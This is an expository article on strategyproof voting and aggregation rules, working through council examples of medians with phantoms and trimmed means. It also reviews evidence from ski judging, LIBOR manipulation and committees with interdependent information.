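Suppose a rule cannot be manipulated, and the result is 30 when a member writes 70. If writing 100 instead raised the result to 50, a member with peak 70 would gain by writing 100. If it raised the result to 95, some members with peak 70 would still gain, because single-peaked preferences allow them to prefer 95 to 30. If it lowered the result to 25, a member with peak 100 would gain by writing 70. So the result must be 30 whether the member writes 70 or 100. More generally, a member whose report is above the result cannot change it by writing a higher number, and a member whose report is below the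 result cannot change it by writing a lower one. This property is usually called *uncompromisingness*.

All reports above the result can therefore move to 100, and all those below it to 0, without changing the result. Let q₀ be the result when all five members write 0, q₁ the result when one member writes 100 and the other four write 0, and so on up to q₅. By anonymity, it does not matter which members write 100, so these six numbers are well defined. They never decrease from q₀ to q₅, because under a strategyproof rule, raising a report never lowers the result.

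Suppose first that the result for an ordinary set of reports differs from all of them, with two reports above it and three below. Moving the reports to the ends shows that the result must be q₂. Among the five reports and the six q's, at most five numbers are higher than q₂, namely two reports and q₃, q₄ and q₅. At most five are lower, namely three reports and q₀ and q₁. So q₂ is the median of the eleven numbers.

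Suppose instead that the result equals one member's report, with two reports above it and two below. Moving that member's report to 0 cannot raise the result and moving it to 100 cannot lower it, so the result lies between q₂ and q₃. Again at most five numbers in the list are higher and at most five are lower. The same argument works for any other split of the reports. The rule is therefore a median with the six q's as phantoms.

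The argument also provides a way to test a claim that a rule is strategyproof and anonymous. For a rule with five senders, the results of six trial votes with reports of 0 and 100 would be its phantoms. For the ordinary median, these are 0, 0, 0, 100, 100 and 100. If the rule ever gives a result other than the median of the reports and these phantoms, the claim is false. The mean fails this test because its trial results are 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, which would imply a result of 40 for the council, but the mean of the honest reports is 44.

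Jennings and colleagues also show that under a strategyproof rule of this kind, changing one report by a pound never changes the result by more than a pound. A formula that uses only the reported peaks therefore cannot be strategyproof for all single-peaked preferences if its result can jump suddenly.

### Unequal senders and gaps in the scale

Without anonymity, the designer chooses a number for every subset of senders, including the empty one. For each subset, the rule finds the highest value among the members' reports and the subset's number. The result is the lowest of these highest values. Massó and Moreno de Barreda interpret the numbers as a distribution of power. The members of a subset can keep the result from exceeding their subset's number by all reporting that number or less, whatever the others report.

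Suppose the council wants to use the median but let its chair cap the grant at 50. The designer gives the number 0 to every subset of three or more members, 50 to the chair alone and to the chair with one other member, and 100 to all other subsets. If the chair wants 10 and the others want 60, 70, 80 and 90, the median is 70 but the result is 50. Neither the chair nor anyone else can do better by misreporting. In the extreme case, the designer gives 0 to every subset that contains a certain member and 100 to every other subset, which makes that member a dictator.

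More rules are strategyproof if the designer knows that preferences are *symmetric*, meaning that a sender always prefers whichever of two results is nearer the peak, even when they lie on opposite sides of it. Suppose that grants strictly between 20 and 60 pounds are useless, because 20 pays for a footpath and 60 for a road. The clerk could take the ordinary median and, if it falls in this gap, round it to the nearer end, so the council's median of 30 becomes 20. Massó and Moreno de Barreda prove that rules of this kind are strategyproof under symmetric preferences. The rounding must switch from 20 to 60 exactly halfway across the gap, at 40, no phantom may lie inside the gap, and if the median is exactly 40, higher reports must never lead to a lower choice. Apart from generalized medians, with or without anonymity, these are the only strategyproof rules for symmetric preferences.

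The additional rules can be manipulated if preferences are single-peaked but not symmetric. Suppose the middle member has a peak of 35 but prefers the road at 60 to the footpath at 20, while the others report 10, 20, 70 and 90. An honest report leads to 20 and a report of 45 leads to 60, so the member gains by misreporting. The additional rules all involve jumps, and Freeman and colleagues note that assuming symmetric preferences adds no strategyproof rules if rules must be continuous.

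### Evenly spaced phantoms

In the last row of the table of phantoms, phantoms at 20, 40, 60 and 80 divide the scale into five equal parts. The result for the council is 40, the same as the equilibrium result under the mean. Renault and Trannoy prove that the two results always agree when senders have equal weight.

This happens because strategic senders under the mean nearly all write 0 or 100, so they act as the extreme voters of the previous argument. If k of the n senders write 100 and the rest write 0, the mean is 100k/n. For five senders, the possible values are 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. The 0 and 100 cancel when we take a median, which leaves four phantoms at 20, 40, 60 and 80. The council's equilibrium result of 40 is the median of the five peaks and four phantoms, because two peaks and two phantoms lie above it and three peaks and one phantom lie below it.

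In the remaining case, one sender brings the mean exactly to their own peak. The middle member does this if their peak is 45 instead of 30. The median of the peaks 10, 20, 45, 70 and 90 together with the phantoms is also 45.

A designer can therefore use honest reports to get the same result that the mean gives when members report strategically. The clerk collects the peaks and adds evenly spaced phantoms, and the members no longer need to guess what the others will write. This removes the mean's unfairness to honest people, because the result is the same whether the members who want 70 and 90 write their peaks or 100.

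Other averaging rules also have phantoms. *Generalized average rules as stable Nash mechanisms to implement generalized median rules* (Yamamura and Kawasaki, 2013) extends Renault and Trannoy's result to a wider class of rules, including those that apply an increasing function to the mean. Suppose the council squares the mean and divides by 100, so that a mean of 50 leads to a grant of 25. By the same reasoning, the phantoms are at 4, 16, 36 and 64, and the equilibrium grant is 30. To produce this grant, the member who wants 30 has to report about 74.

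Spacing the phantoms evenly also makes the median fair in one sense. When people divide a budget between two uses, Freeman and colleagues call a rule *proportional* if it splits the money by the number of people favoring each use whenever each person wants the whole budget to go to a single use. If 100 people want everything for the first use and 99 want everything for the second, the ordinary median gives the first use the whole budget, while a proportional rule gives it 100/199, or slightly more than half. Freeman and colleagues prove that the median with evenly spaced phantoms is the only rule for two uses that is anonymous, continuous, strategyproof and proportional.

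The proof follows directly from Moulin's theorem. When k of n senders report 100 and the rest report 0, proportionality requires a result of 100k/n. The phantoms are the results of these extreme votes, so proportionality fixes all of them. Jennings and colleagues show that the conclusion holds without assuming anonymity or continuity. When a budget is divided among three or more uses, separate medians may not add up to the budget, so Freeman and colleagues move the phantoms to correct the total.

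When preferences are less extreme, the rule stays proportional by requiring more support for larger grants. On the council, a grant of 20 needs one member who wants at least that much, a grant of 40 needs two, and a grant of 60 needs three. Two members want at least 40, and the same two want at least 60. That is enough support for 40 but not for 60, so the result is 40. Under the ordinary median, three members decide the result and the other two may have no influence.

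When the number of senders is not known in advance, the designer needs a rule for every group size. Jennings and colleagues describe such a family of rules with a single curve, which gives a phantom's position for each share of senders who report the top of the scale. If the phantoms are evenly spaced, the curve is a straight line, so with four senders the phantoms are at 25, 50 and 75. Jennings and colleagues prove that an anonymous strategyproof family uses the same curve for all group sizes exactly when it is *consistent*, which means that if two groups would each choose 40 separately, they also choose 40 when they vote together.

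Evenly spaced phantoms offer some protection where single-peakedness is in doubt. Arribillaga and Massó (2016), in *Comparing generalized median voter schemes according to their manipulability*, compare rules by the set of preferences that would ever give a sender an opportunity to manipulate. With all n + 1 phantoms listed in order, one rule is at least as manipulable as another if its interval from the lowest to the highest phantom contains the other's, and its interval from the second-lowest to the second-highest does too. For the council's ordinary median, both intervals run from 0 to 100. With evenly spaced phantoms, the second interval runs only from 20 to 80, so the ordinary median is more manipulable. No anonymous generalized median is more manipulable than the ordinary one, and rules that ignore the reports altogether are the least manipulable. The comparison does not measure how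 often manipulation would occur or how much damage it would do.

A drawback of evenly spaced phantoms is that the result depends on where the scale ends. If the council raises the maximum grant from 100 to 200 pounds and nobody's peak changes, the phantoms move to 40, 80, 120 and 160, and the result rises from 40 to 70. The ordinary median stays at 30. A person who sets the limits of the scale can thus influence the result without sending a report, and strategyproofness does not prevent this because it concerns only the senders. Evenly spaced phantoms suit a budget share, which has natural ends at 0 and 100 percent, better than a sum of money with an arbitrary ceiling.

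## Trimmed means: discarding the highest and lowest reports

A *trimmed mean* is the average of the reports that remain after the clerk discards an equal number of the highest and lowest. Figure skating, American farm programs and the interest-rate benchmark LIBOR have all used one. If the clerk discards ω reports at each end, n − 2ω of the n reports count. For the five-member council, ω = 0 gives the mean, ω = 1 gives the *Olympic mean*, and ω = 2 gives the median.

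Many people believe that trimming stops manipulation because it discards extreme reports. The International Organization of Securities Commissions, a body of market regulators, recommended trimmed means in 2013, saying they reduce "the individual incentive to try to manipulate" (quoted in Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski, 2026, *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*).

A discarded report still affects which other reports count. If the council members write their true peaks of 10, 20, 30, 70 and 90, the Olympic mean drops the 10 and the 90 and averages the rest, which gives 40. If the member who wants 70 writes 100 instead, the clerk discards the 100 but has to keep the 90, and the average of 20, 30 and 90 is 46.7. Under the ordinary mean, the same exaggeration would have raised the result from 44 to 50. Trimming makes the exaggeration slightly more rewarding, with a gain of 6.7 pounds instead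 of 6, because each report that counts now has a weight of one third instead of one fifth.

Trimming does limit how far exaggeration helps. For the member who wants 70, any report of 90 or more would have had the same effect as 100, so this member would gain nothing more if the scale had no upper limit. Trimming also removes the incentive to exaggerate for the two outermost members as long as everyone else is honest, because the clerk is already discarding their slips. The other three can all gain by exaggerating. But once the member who wants 70 has written 100, the slip marked 90 counts, and its writer can raise the result to 50 by changing it to 100 as well.

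### Where the exaggeration ends

Louis and colleagues work out the result of this process when an odd number of senders have single-peaked preferences, know one another's peaks, and must report within a fixed scale. Nash equilibrium doesn't narrow down the result, because when ω is at least 1, any unanimous set of reports is an equilibrium, just as under the median.

Louis and colleagues instead use *strong equilibrium*, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1959. A set of reports is a strong equilibrium if no group of senders can all gain by changing their reports together. Five slips of 50 are not a strong equilibrium. The three members who want 30 or less could each write 20, which would lower the Olympic mean to 30, and all three prefer 30 to 50. Critics object that the concept allows a group to make any deal, including one that some of its members would then break. Louis and colleagues reply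 that in these games a weaker concept, which ignores such unstable deals, selects the same equilibria.

Their theorem states that every trimmed mean has a strong equilibrium and that all its strong equilibria give the same result. Unless the rule is the median, everyone who wants less than this result writes 0 and everyone who wants more writes 100. If the members who want a lower result had any slips that counted and were above 0, they could together lower the result a little and all be better off. Similarly, the members who want a higher result could together raise it if any of their slips that counted were below 100. Only a member whose peak equals the result has a reason to write something in between.

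On the council, three members write 0 and two write 100. The clerk discards one 0 and one 100 and averages the remaining 0, 0 and 100, so the grant is 33.3 pounds. Neither the three who want a smaller grant nor the two who want a larger one can move it any further in their favor.

The same count gives the phantoms. Suppose j of the n senders write the top of the scale and the rest write the bottom. After the clerk drops ω reports at each end, n − 2ω remain, and j − ω of these are at the top. As a fraction of the scale, the trimmed mean is

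κ_j = (j − ω)/(n − 2ω), for j = 1, …, n − 1,

with 0 in place of any negative value and 1 in place of any value above 1. Louis and colleagues prove that the strategic result is the median of the n peaks and these n − 1 phantoms. With ω = 0 the formula becomes j/n, which gives the evenly spaced phantoms of the ordinary mean.

| Dropped at each end | Honest result | Phantoms | Strategic reports | Strategic result |
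|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (mean) | 44 | 20, 40, 60, 80 | 0, 0, 0, 100, 100 | 40 |
| 1 (Olympic mean) | 40 | 0, 33.3, 66.7, 100 | 0, 0, 0, 100, 100 | 33.3 |
| 2 (median) | 30 | 0, 0, 100, 100 | 0, 0, 30, 100, 100, or the true peaks | 30 |

The mean and the Olympic mean produce identical reports and differ only in how many of them they average. As with the mean, a designer can reproduce the Olympic mean's strategic result by taking the median of the honest peaks and the rule's phantoms.

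Trimming does reduce the middle member's exaggeration. If that member wanted 45 instead of 30, they could bring the result to exactly 45 by writing 25 under the mean, 35 under the Olympic mean and 45 under the median. The range of peaks for which a member can do this is 100/(n − 2ω) pounds wide, which is 20 pounds under the mean and 33.3 under the Olympic mean. Under the median, only one slip counts and the range covers the whole scale, so the median alone makes honesty safe. In a council of 501 that discards 125 slips at each end, the range is about 40 pence wide, so nearly everyone should write 0 or 100 even though the clerk discards half the slips.

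### What trimming does to the result

As ω grows, the phantoms move from the middle of the scale toward its ends. Louis and colleagues prove that more trimming therefore never moves the strategic result away from the median peak or closer to the middle of the scale. Neither is guaranteed when reports are honest. In one of their examples, converted to the council's scale, the peaks are 0, 0, 30, 36 and 100. Honest reports give 33.2 under the mean, 22 under the Olympic mean and 30 under the median, while strategic reports give 36, 33.3 and 30.

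A committee that adopts trimming to get more moderate decisions may thus get the opposite. Louis and colleagues suggest that the best way to moderate a result might be not to trim. In *Trimming extreme reports in preference aggregation*, the published version of the work, Louis, Nuñez and Xefteris (2023) add that trimming raises the average payoff but lowers the payoff of whoever does worst. The council example shows both effects. As ω rises from 0 to 1 to 2, the total distance between the grant and the five peaks falls from 140 pounds to 133.3 to 130, while the distance for the worst-off member, who wants 90, grows from 50 pounds to 56.7 to 60.

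### An experiment with groups of five

To test whether people behave this way, Louis and colleagues recruited 135 students at the University of Cyprus and assigned 45 to each of the three rules. In each of about 80 rounds, the software formed new groups of five, and each group chose a whole number from 1 to 100. Every participant had an assigned peak and earned 100 points minus the distance between that peak and the group's result. Participants saw all five peaks, watched the others' votes as they came in, and could revise their own until time ran out.

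| Rule | Result's distance from equilibrium | Result's distance from honest outcome | Result's distance from median peak | Vote's distance from voter's own peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.6 | 8.5 | 17.0 | 20.3 |
| Olympic mean | 6.3 | 9.4 | 13.3 | 19.5 |
| Median | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 12.5 |

All the figures are averages. Under the mean and the Olympic mean, most votes were at one end of the scale, and the results were closer to the equilibrium than to what honest votes would have given. When Louis and colleagues fitted the results as a blend of the two predictions, the equilibrium received a weight of 77 percent and honesty 23 percent. Switching to the median changed how far people voted from their peaks, but dropping only the highest and lowest votes barely did, and the difference between 20.3 and 19.5 is not statistically significant.

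The averages hide differences within the groups. The two outermost members voted somewhat closer to their peaks under the Olympic mean (16.8 away) than under the mean (18.7), as one would expect, since the Olympic mean often discards their votes. Under the median they voted 18.6 away, probably because their exact number hardly ever affected the result. The member with the median peak, whose number did affect it, voted only 2.8 away from that peak.

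These conditions favored the theory. Few real panelists can watch one another's reports arrive, and Louis and colleagues chose sets of peaks for which the rules should give different results. With peaks drawn at random, the choice of rule would often have mattered less.

### Ski judges before and after trimming

Evidence from outside the laboratory is more favorable to trimming. Krumer and colleagues studied freeski halfpipe, in which judges score each run from 0 to 100. Until the 2018/19 season, the result was the plain average of five judges' scores. The international ski federation then moved to six judges, occasionally seven, and began dropping the highest and lowest scores. Some judges come from the same country as the skier and may therefore be biased.

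In 29,383 scores, judges on untrimmed panels gave their compatriots 0.37 points more than the other judges gave the same run. On trimmed panels the gap was 0.13 points, too small to distinguish from zero. In men's competitions before the change, the compatriot judge gave the panel's highest score 28 percent of the time, compared with the 20 percent expected by chance. After the change, the compatriot judge did so 19 percent of the time, compared with the 17 percent expected by chance.

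Krumer and colleagues conclude that trimming makes judges more sincere, but their evidence is weaker than this suggests. The fall of 0.24 points in the overall gap is not statistically significant. The gap fell from 0.64 to 0.11 in men's finals but only from 0.48 to 0.47 in women's. They calculate that the larger panel could explain a reduction of at most 20 percent, whereas the overall gap shrank by 66 percent. However, soon after the change, the federation also introduced an automatic alert for scores far from the rest. The alert might have restrained judges too, although the spread of scores did not narrow.

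If the effect is real, it probably works through reputation. The official results show the discarded scores crossed out next to the judge's number, so a judge who wants to look impartial has a reason to avoid giving a score that will be discarded. The model of Louis and colleagues doesn't include this motive, because its senders care only about the result. A secret ballot would remove the motive without changing how the trimmed mean is calculated.

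### LIBOR

Banks on the LIBOR panels had far more at stake than the judges. Bonaldi (2023), in *Motives and Consequences of Libor Strategic Reporting*, cites an estimate that contracts worth about $400 trillion depended on LIBOR in mid-2018. Every working day, each bank stated the rate at which it could borrow from other banks just before 11 a.m., without having to cite an actual loan. For US dollars, the panel had 16 to 18 banks, and the calculation agent discarded the four highest and four lowest rates and averaged the rest.

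Eisl, Jankowitsch and Subrahmanyam (2012) report in *Are Interest Rate Fixings Fixed?* that the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission fined Barclays $200 million in the summer of 2012 for false reporting and attempted manipulation of LIBOR and its euro counterpart, Euribor, from as early as 2005. Messages that the authorities released showed evidence of manipulation on particular days. UBS settled for $1.5 billion that December, and Bonaldi puts total fines and settlements by May 2015 at more than $9 billion. Investigators relied on messages and phone calls because a false submission did not stand out among honest rates, which differed between banks and changed from day to day.

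A single bank could move the rate despite trimming, and Eisl and colleagues call the belief that it couldn't a common misconception. On June 29, 2012, the seven banks on the Australian dollar panel submitted 3.90, 3.99, 4.00, 4.00, 4.01, 4.02 and 4.03 percent. Dropping the highest and lowest rates and averaging the rest gave 4.004. If the lowest bank had submitted 4.03 instead, the rule would have discarded 3.99 and one of the two 4.03s, and the result would have been 4.012, a rise of 0.8 *basis points*, or hundredths of a percentage point. Even a change this small could be valuable. Deutsche Bank calculated in September 2008 that it stood to gain or lose 68 million euros for each basis point.

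On that day the median would have moved even more, from 4.00 to 4.01. The median is still strategyproof, meaning that senders do best by reporting their peaks, but the LIBOR panels had to report their borrowing costs. A bank that earns more when LIBOR rises has a peak far above its own cost, like the engineer who hopes to win the repair contract, so it would still do well to submit a high rate under the median. With such a panel, the median can at best limit the damage.

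To measure the damage, Eisl and colleagues took each day's submissions from January 2005 to June 2012, raised the lowest one, two or three to match the highest, and recalculated the rate. The table gives the average change in basis points.

| Rule | US dollar, 1 bank | US dollar, 3 banks | Australian dollar, 1 bank | Australian dollar, 3 banks | Euribor, 1 bank | Euribor, 3 banks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
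| Mean | 0.74 | 1.88 | 1.46 | 3.28 | 0.37 | 0.97 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.45 | 1.50 | 1.13 | 3.47 | 0.17 | 0.54 |
| Median | 0.27 | 1.14 | 0.98 | 3.82 | 0.08 | 0.27 |

In most cases the median does best and the plain mean worst, but the order reverses when three banks collude on the Australian panel, which had only seven or eight members. With seven banks, moving the three lowest rates to the top makes the old highest rate the new median, whereas the mean still gives some weight to the four honest banks. Larger panels are also harder to manipulate, and Euribor, with around 40 banks, was the hardest to move under every rule. In the published version, *The Manipulation Potential of Libor and Euribor*, Eisl, Jankowitsch and Subrahmanyam (2017) also conclude that other ways of setting the rate could significantly reduce the effect of manipulation.

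These calculations show what banks could have done if the rest of the panel had kept its submissions unchanged. They also treat the recorded submissions as honest, though some were probably false already. Eisl and colleagues mention work by Snider and Youle that found submissions bunched near the cut-off points. A bank with a stake in the rate would be expected to stop there, because going further makes the lie bigger without changing the result.

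Bonaldi tried to estimate what banks did, using a model that infers their borrowing costs and motives from their submissions. In the model, a bank may want to shift LIBOR because its contracts depend on the rate, or it may want to appear sound. Appearances mattered because the administrator published each submission under the bank's name, and a bank that admitted to paying more than its rivals to borrow could frighten its lenders. Bonaldi recounts a report that in 2010 an executive at Société Générale ordered lower submissions after complaining that the bank's were higher than other banks'.

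By this estimate, LIBOR was too low by at least 22 to 25 basis points on average in the months after Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, mostly because banks wanted to appear sound. For the two years before September 2007, Bonaldi finds hardly any distortion, even though court documents describe attempts to manipulate the rate from 2005 on. The size of the estimate depends on assuming that all the banks had the same average borrowing costs, but the ranking of the two motives did not change when Bonaldi dropped that assumption.

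Changing the formula does not discourage a bank from lowering its submission to reassure lenders, because the low number reassures them even if the rule discards it. Trimming and the median also cannot correct the result when most banks on the panel misreport in the same direction, because the middle reports are then false too.

Later reforms therefore changed more than the formula. From April 2013, the administrator withheld each bank's submission for three months, which made it less useful as a signal of the bank's health. Regulators then steered markets toward benchmarks calculated from actual transactions, and the US dollar panel made its last submissions in June 2023. Its main replacement is SOFR, which the Federal Reserve Bank of New York calculates as the volume-weighted median rate on overnight loans secured by US government debt. The Bank of England's sterling benchmark, SONIA, is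 a trimmed mean that keeps the middle half, by volume, of the rates on overnight deposits. Distorting either benchmark now requires lending or borrowing real money at an unfavorable rate.

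## Committees whose members hold information the others need

Preferences are *interdependent* when one member's private information changes what the others would want. For example, a central banker on a rate-setting committee may change her mind when a colleague reports that orders are collapsing in one region. By contrast, a LIBOR bank that earned more from a high rate wanted a high rate whatever the other banks knew. *Collective Decisions with Interdependent Valuations* (Grüner and Kiel, 2001) compares the mean and the median for committees with interdependent preferences, with the council of the European Central Bank as one application.

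### From private tastes to a shared interest

Suppose each council member has a *signal* s, the grant that the member's own evidence and tastes point to. Gershkov, Kleiner and colleagues (2022), in *Voting with Interdependent Values*, write a member's peak as

p = w·s + (1 − w)·(average of the other members' signals)

The weight w that members put on their own signals runs from 1/n to 1. At w = 1 tastes are purely private, as in the earlier sections. At w = 1/n every signal counts equally for everyone, so all members have the same peak, which is the average of all the signals. They would agree if they could pool what they know. Real committees can lie in between. Gershkov and colleagues cite an estimate by Chappell and others that the chairman of the Federal Reserve's twelve-member rate committee gave his own signal a weight of 0.15 to 0.20, compared with 0.08 under equal weighting.

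Let the council's signals be 10, 20, 30, 70 and 90, with w = 0.6. For the member with signal 70, the other four signals average 37.5, so that member's peak is 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 37.5 = 57. The five peaks are 27, 32, 37, 57 and 67. No member can work out their own peak when filling in the slip, because it depends on four signals they have not seen.

The peaks average 44, the same as the signals, for every w. So if each member's loss is the squared distance between the grant and their peak, the average signal is the grant with the smallest total loss. The calculations below assume such losses, and signals that are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100.

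### What it means to be the middle report

Under the median, the exact number that the member with signal 70 reports matters only if it is the middle report, with two colleagues reporting less and two reporting more. If reports rise with signals, two of the other signals are then below 70 and average 35, and two are above 70 and average 85. Together the four average 60, so the member should report 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 60 = 66. Assuming instead that the other signals average 50 would give 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 50 = 62. When the member's report is not in the middle, changing it from 62 to 66 almost never matters, so the member can safely report as if it were.

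By the same reasoning, a member with signal 30 writes 34 instead of 38. Grüner and Kiel showed that such reports form an equilibrium. The council members then write 18, 26, 34, 66 and 82, and the grant is 34.

The median rule no longer guarantees that members won't regret their reports, as it does when peaks are fixed. Once the clerk reads out the slips, the middle member can infer that the other signals average 47.5, not the 40 that being in the middle had suggested. That member now wants 37 and wishes they had written it. The advice to write 34 was also only as reliable as the member's beliefs about the others. If one colleague writes 100 whatever the evidence, the member can learn nothing about that colleague's signal from the slip's position, so the calculation changes.

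### The mean and the median compared

The mean also has an equilibrium here, even when members may write any number. Rausser and colleagues describe its main property: whatever signal a member receives, the result they can expect is the one they want. The reports follow from this. The member with signal 70 expects to want 62, which is 12 above the midpoint, and expects the others' reports to average 50. Moving the mean of five slips by 12 takes a report of 50 + 5 × 12 = 110. In general,

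report = 50 + n·w·(s − 50)

Exaggeration under the mean had no limit when members knew one another's peaks. It stops here because no member knows which way the others will exaggerate, and each expects the others' exaggerations to cancel out on average. In any particular case they may not. The council's slips read −70, −40, −10, 110 and 170, with a mean of 32. The average signal was 6 below the midpoint, and exaggeration tripled that gap to 18.

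Which rule does better depends on the factor n·w. If interests are fully shared, the factor is 1. Nobody exaggerates, the mean equals the average signal, and every member gets exactly what they want. The median does worse because it uses only the middle member's information, and with five members it typically misses the average signal by 6.2 pounds (root mean square, as for all typical errors here). If tastes are purely private, the factor is n, so with five members the mean overreacts fivefold and typically misses by 51.6 pounds, against 9.8 for the median. The mean is therefore better when interdependence is strong. For five members, the median becomes better as interdependence weakens and w rises above about 0.3. Once w passes 0.4, the council would do better to ignore the slips and always grant 50 than to average them without limits.

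### Limits on reports

Rosar (2015), in *Continuous decisions by a committee*, found that a designer can improve the mean rule by restricting the reports members may submit. If signals are uniformly distributed and the designer chooses the set of allowed reports to maximize the members' total payoff, the mean outperforms the median for any number of members and any degree of interdependence. In large groups, the result extends to a general class of distributions.

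Suppose the council's clerk accepts only reports from 20 to 80. Members who would have written a number outside that range now write the nearest limit, so the slips are 20, 20, 20, 80 and 80. Their mean is 44, which equals the average signal. The exact match is a coincidence, but the improvement over 32 is typical. The limits restrain the members with extreme signals, who would have exaggerated most, while every slip still affects the result. However, some detail is lost, since signals of 70 and 90 now produce the same slip.

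Limits that are too wide do not correct the overreaction, and limits that are too narrow keep the grant close to 50 whatever the members know. Under the assumptions used here, the best symmetric limits lie 50·n·w/(2·n·w − 1) pounds on either side of 50. The table gives the typical error in pounds for five members.

| Weight on own signal (w) | Mean, no limits | Mean, reports from 0 to 100 | Mean, best limits | Median |
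|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (shared interest) | 0 | 0 | 0 (0 to 100) | 6.2 |
| 0.3 | 6.5 | 4.3 | 3.2 (12.5 to 87.5) | 6.2 |
| 0.6 | 25.8 | 8.6 | 5.2 (20 to 80) | 7.2 |
| 1 (private tastes) | 51.6 | 10.3 | 5.7 (22.2 to 77.8) | 9.8 |

When w is 0.6 or more, the natural ends of the scale are not tight enough as limits, and the median still beats the mean. Limiting reports under the median rule would not let it match the mean with tighter limits, because the median depends only on the middle signal, and even the best possible use of that signal leaves a typical error of 6.2 pounds.

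In an earlier study of the same kind of problem, *Essays in mechanism design*, Rosar (2007) concluded that a designer should never disregard the most extreme positions, but should limit how far any one member can move the decision. A trimmed mean goes against this advice by discarding the extreme slips. With limits of 20 and 80, all five slips count and none can move the grant by more than 12 pounds.

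To set the limits, the designer has to know the size of the group, how much members care about one another's information, and where the signals are likely to fall. Group size matters because members exaggerate more in larger groups. In a council of 500 with private tastes, the best limits are close to 25 and 75, and nearly everyone writes one or the other, which amounts to Kawamura's yes-or-no question. Misjudging the signals can lead to a bad decision. If the clerk sets limits of 22.2 and 77.8 and all five members turn out to want more than 80, the grant stops at 77.8, whereas the median would have risen with their reports. When tastes are private, a designer can use the median without any of this knowledge, which is a good reason for a designer who lacks it to accept the median's larger error.

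### Why wider limits did no harm on the expert panel

Rausser and colleagues found that, on panels with symmetric biases, widening the scale has no effect once it covers every possible finding. This differs from the previous conclusion about limits because the members disagree for different reasons in the two cases.

Rausser and colleagues explain this with their example of a faculty committee. In the private-taste version of Grüner and Kiel's model, the member who investigates a candidate's teaching judges the candidate by teaching alone. The members are alike before they investigate and come to disagree only because of what they learn. In Rausser and colleagues' model, the experts all judge the candidate by the average of the findings and differ only in their known biases.

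Colleagues can predict and offset the exaggeration that comes from a known bias, so a wider scale does not change the mean. In Grüner and Kiel's model, the exaggeration depends on a private signal, so colleagues cannot offset it and a wider scale makes the result swing more. Without limits on the scale, the model with biased experts has no equilibrium, while Grüner and Kiel's still has one, although the result overreacts.

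A designer should therefore ask why a committee's members disagree. Tighter limits can help if they disagree mainly because they have found out different things. If they disagree because of well-known loyalties, tighter limits do not help, and can do harm if they exclude possible findings.

### When a rule can still find the majority's choice

If all the signals were public, a majority of the council would prefer 37, the median peak, to any other grant. That would make 37 the *Condorcet winner*, the option that beats every other in a two-way majority vote. Gershkov and colleagues asked whether any rule can select the Condorcet winner when signals are private.

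The clerk could ask for signals, work out the peaks and adopt the median peak. But if the member with signal 70 writes 100, the clerk will calculate the middle member's peak as 40 instead of 37. The member who lied wants 57, so the lie moves the decision closer to what they want. Gershkov and colleagues prove that when signals can take any value on a scale and w is strictly between 1/n and 1, no rule always selects this Condorcet winner in equilibrium, even if honesty only has to be best on average.

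The prospects for honest reporting are better when there are only two possible signals, because members cannot exaggerate slightly. Suppose that three members have a signal of 100 and two have a signal of 0, again with w = 0.6. The three want 80, the two want 30, and the clerk adopts 80. If one of the two claims a signal of 100, the grant rises to 90, even further from the 30 that member wants. If one of the three claims 0, the majority appears to switch sides and the grant falls to 20, well below the 80 that member wants.

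This can fail if members weigh their own signals differently. With four signals of 100 and one of 0, the clerk adopts 90. A member with signal 100 who cares almost equally about all five signals wants a result of about 80 and can get it by claiming 0.

A council can also find the Condorcet winner by voting in stages in the right order. Let the options be 0, 50 and 100, with w = 0.4. If three members have a signal of 100, they want 70 and prefer the compromise of 50 to 100. If four do, they want 85 and prefer 100. They need to know the split before they can choose, so the council first votes between 0 and 100, announces the count, and then puts the winner against 50. Gershkov and colleagues prove that this procedure has an equilibrium that always elects the Condorcet winner. The guarantee fails if the council announces only the winner of the first vote, includes the compromise in that vote,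 or makes members accept or reject one extreme before they learn the split, as most continental European parliaments do. If members' peaks were fixed, announcing the count would make no difference.

For signals on a full scale, the ordinary median still has majority backing, but in a weaker sense. Gershkov and colleagues show that the median rule's equilibrium result, a grant of 34 in the council's case, would beat every other grant in two-way votes where each member knows only their own signal and reasons about when their vote would be decisive. That backing comes from members who have not seen one another's evidence and who agree on how likely each signal is.

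Very few rules meet the requirement that honesty be each member's best choice whatever the others turn out to know. In *The limits of ex post implementation without transfers*, Feng, Niemeyer and Wu (2023) study rules that use neither payments nor chance, and assume that everyone else is honest. They prove that with continuous signals, if members' preferences differ even slightly and depend even slightly on one another's information, only rules that ignore the reports meet this requirement.

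In their example, two people choose between a safe option worth 0 and a risky one worth, to each person, their own signal plus a fraction of the other's. Suppose the fraction is one half and the rule chooses the risky option only when both people would want it. With signals of −2 and 3, the risky option is worth −0.5 to the first person and 2 to the second, so the rule chooses the safe option. If the second person claims a signal of 5, the risky option appears to be worth 0.5 to the first, so the rule chooses it. Making the second person a dictator does not help either, because they would sometimes want to change the decision if they later learned the first person's signal.

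Feng and Wu (2026), in *Ex Post Strategy-Proofness*, note that with payments many useful rules can meet this standard even when signals are continuous, if both signals and results can be ranked from low to high. Their own standard, which extends strategyproofness to interdependent preferences, is stricter because it requires honesty to be best whatever the others know and whatever they report. In their auction with two bidders, each values the good at their own signal, between 0 and 1, plus a fraction of the other's signal. If that fraction is one half, a bidder's chance of winning can depend on their own signal only when signals come in steps of at least one half, which allows the three levels 0, 0.5 and 1.

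## Resistance to outliers, accuracy and strategyproofness are three different properties

Statisticians and economists use separate measures for how well a rule handles honest errors, self-interested reports, and faulty or malicious reports. A rule that does well on one measure can do badly on the others.

### What each property assumes about the senders

The *breakdown point* of a rule is the smallest share of reports that, if corrupted, can move the result arbitrarily far. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and groups*, trace the idea to Hampel's 1968 dissertation. The corrupt reports can be anything, including typing errors or the work of a saboteur who has read every other slip. If the council's report of 90 becomes 9,000, the mean jumps from 44 to 1,826, and a larger number would move it further, so one corrupt report in five is enough to break the mean. The median stays at 30.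 A saboteur needs three of the five slips to break it, because with only two, the middle slip still lies within the range of the honest ones. For the council, the breakdown point is therefore 1/5 for the mean and 3/5 for the median, and these values approach 0 and 1/2 as the group grows. Park, Kim and Wang (2019), in *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators*, instead use the largest share of corrupt reports that a rule can withstand, which gives 0 and 2/5.

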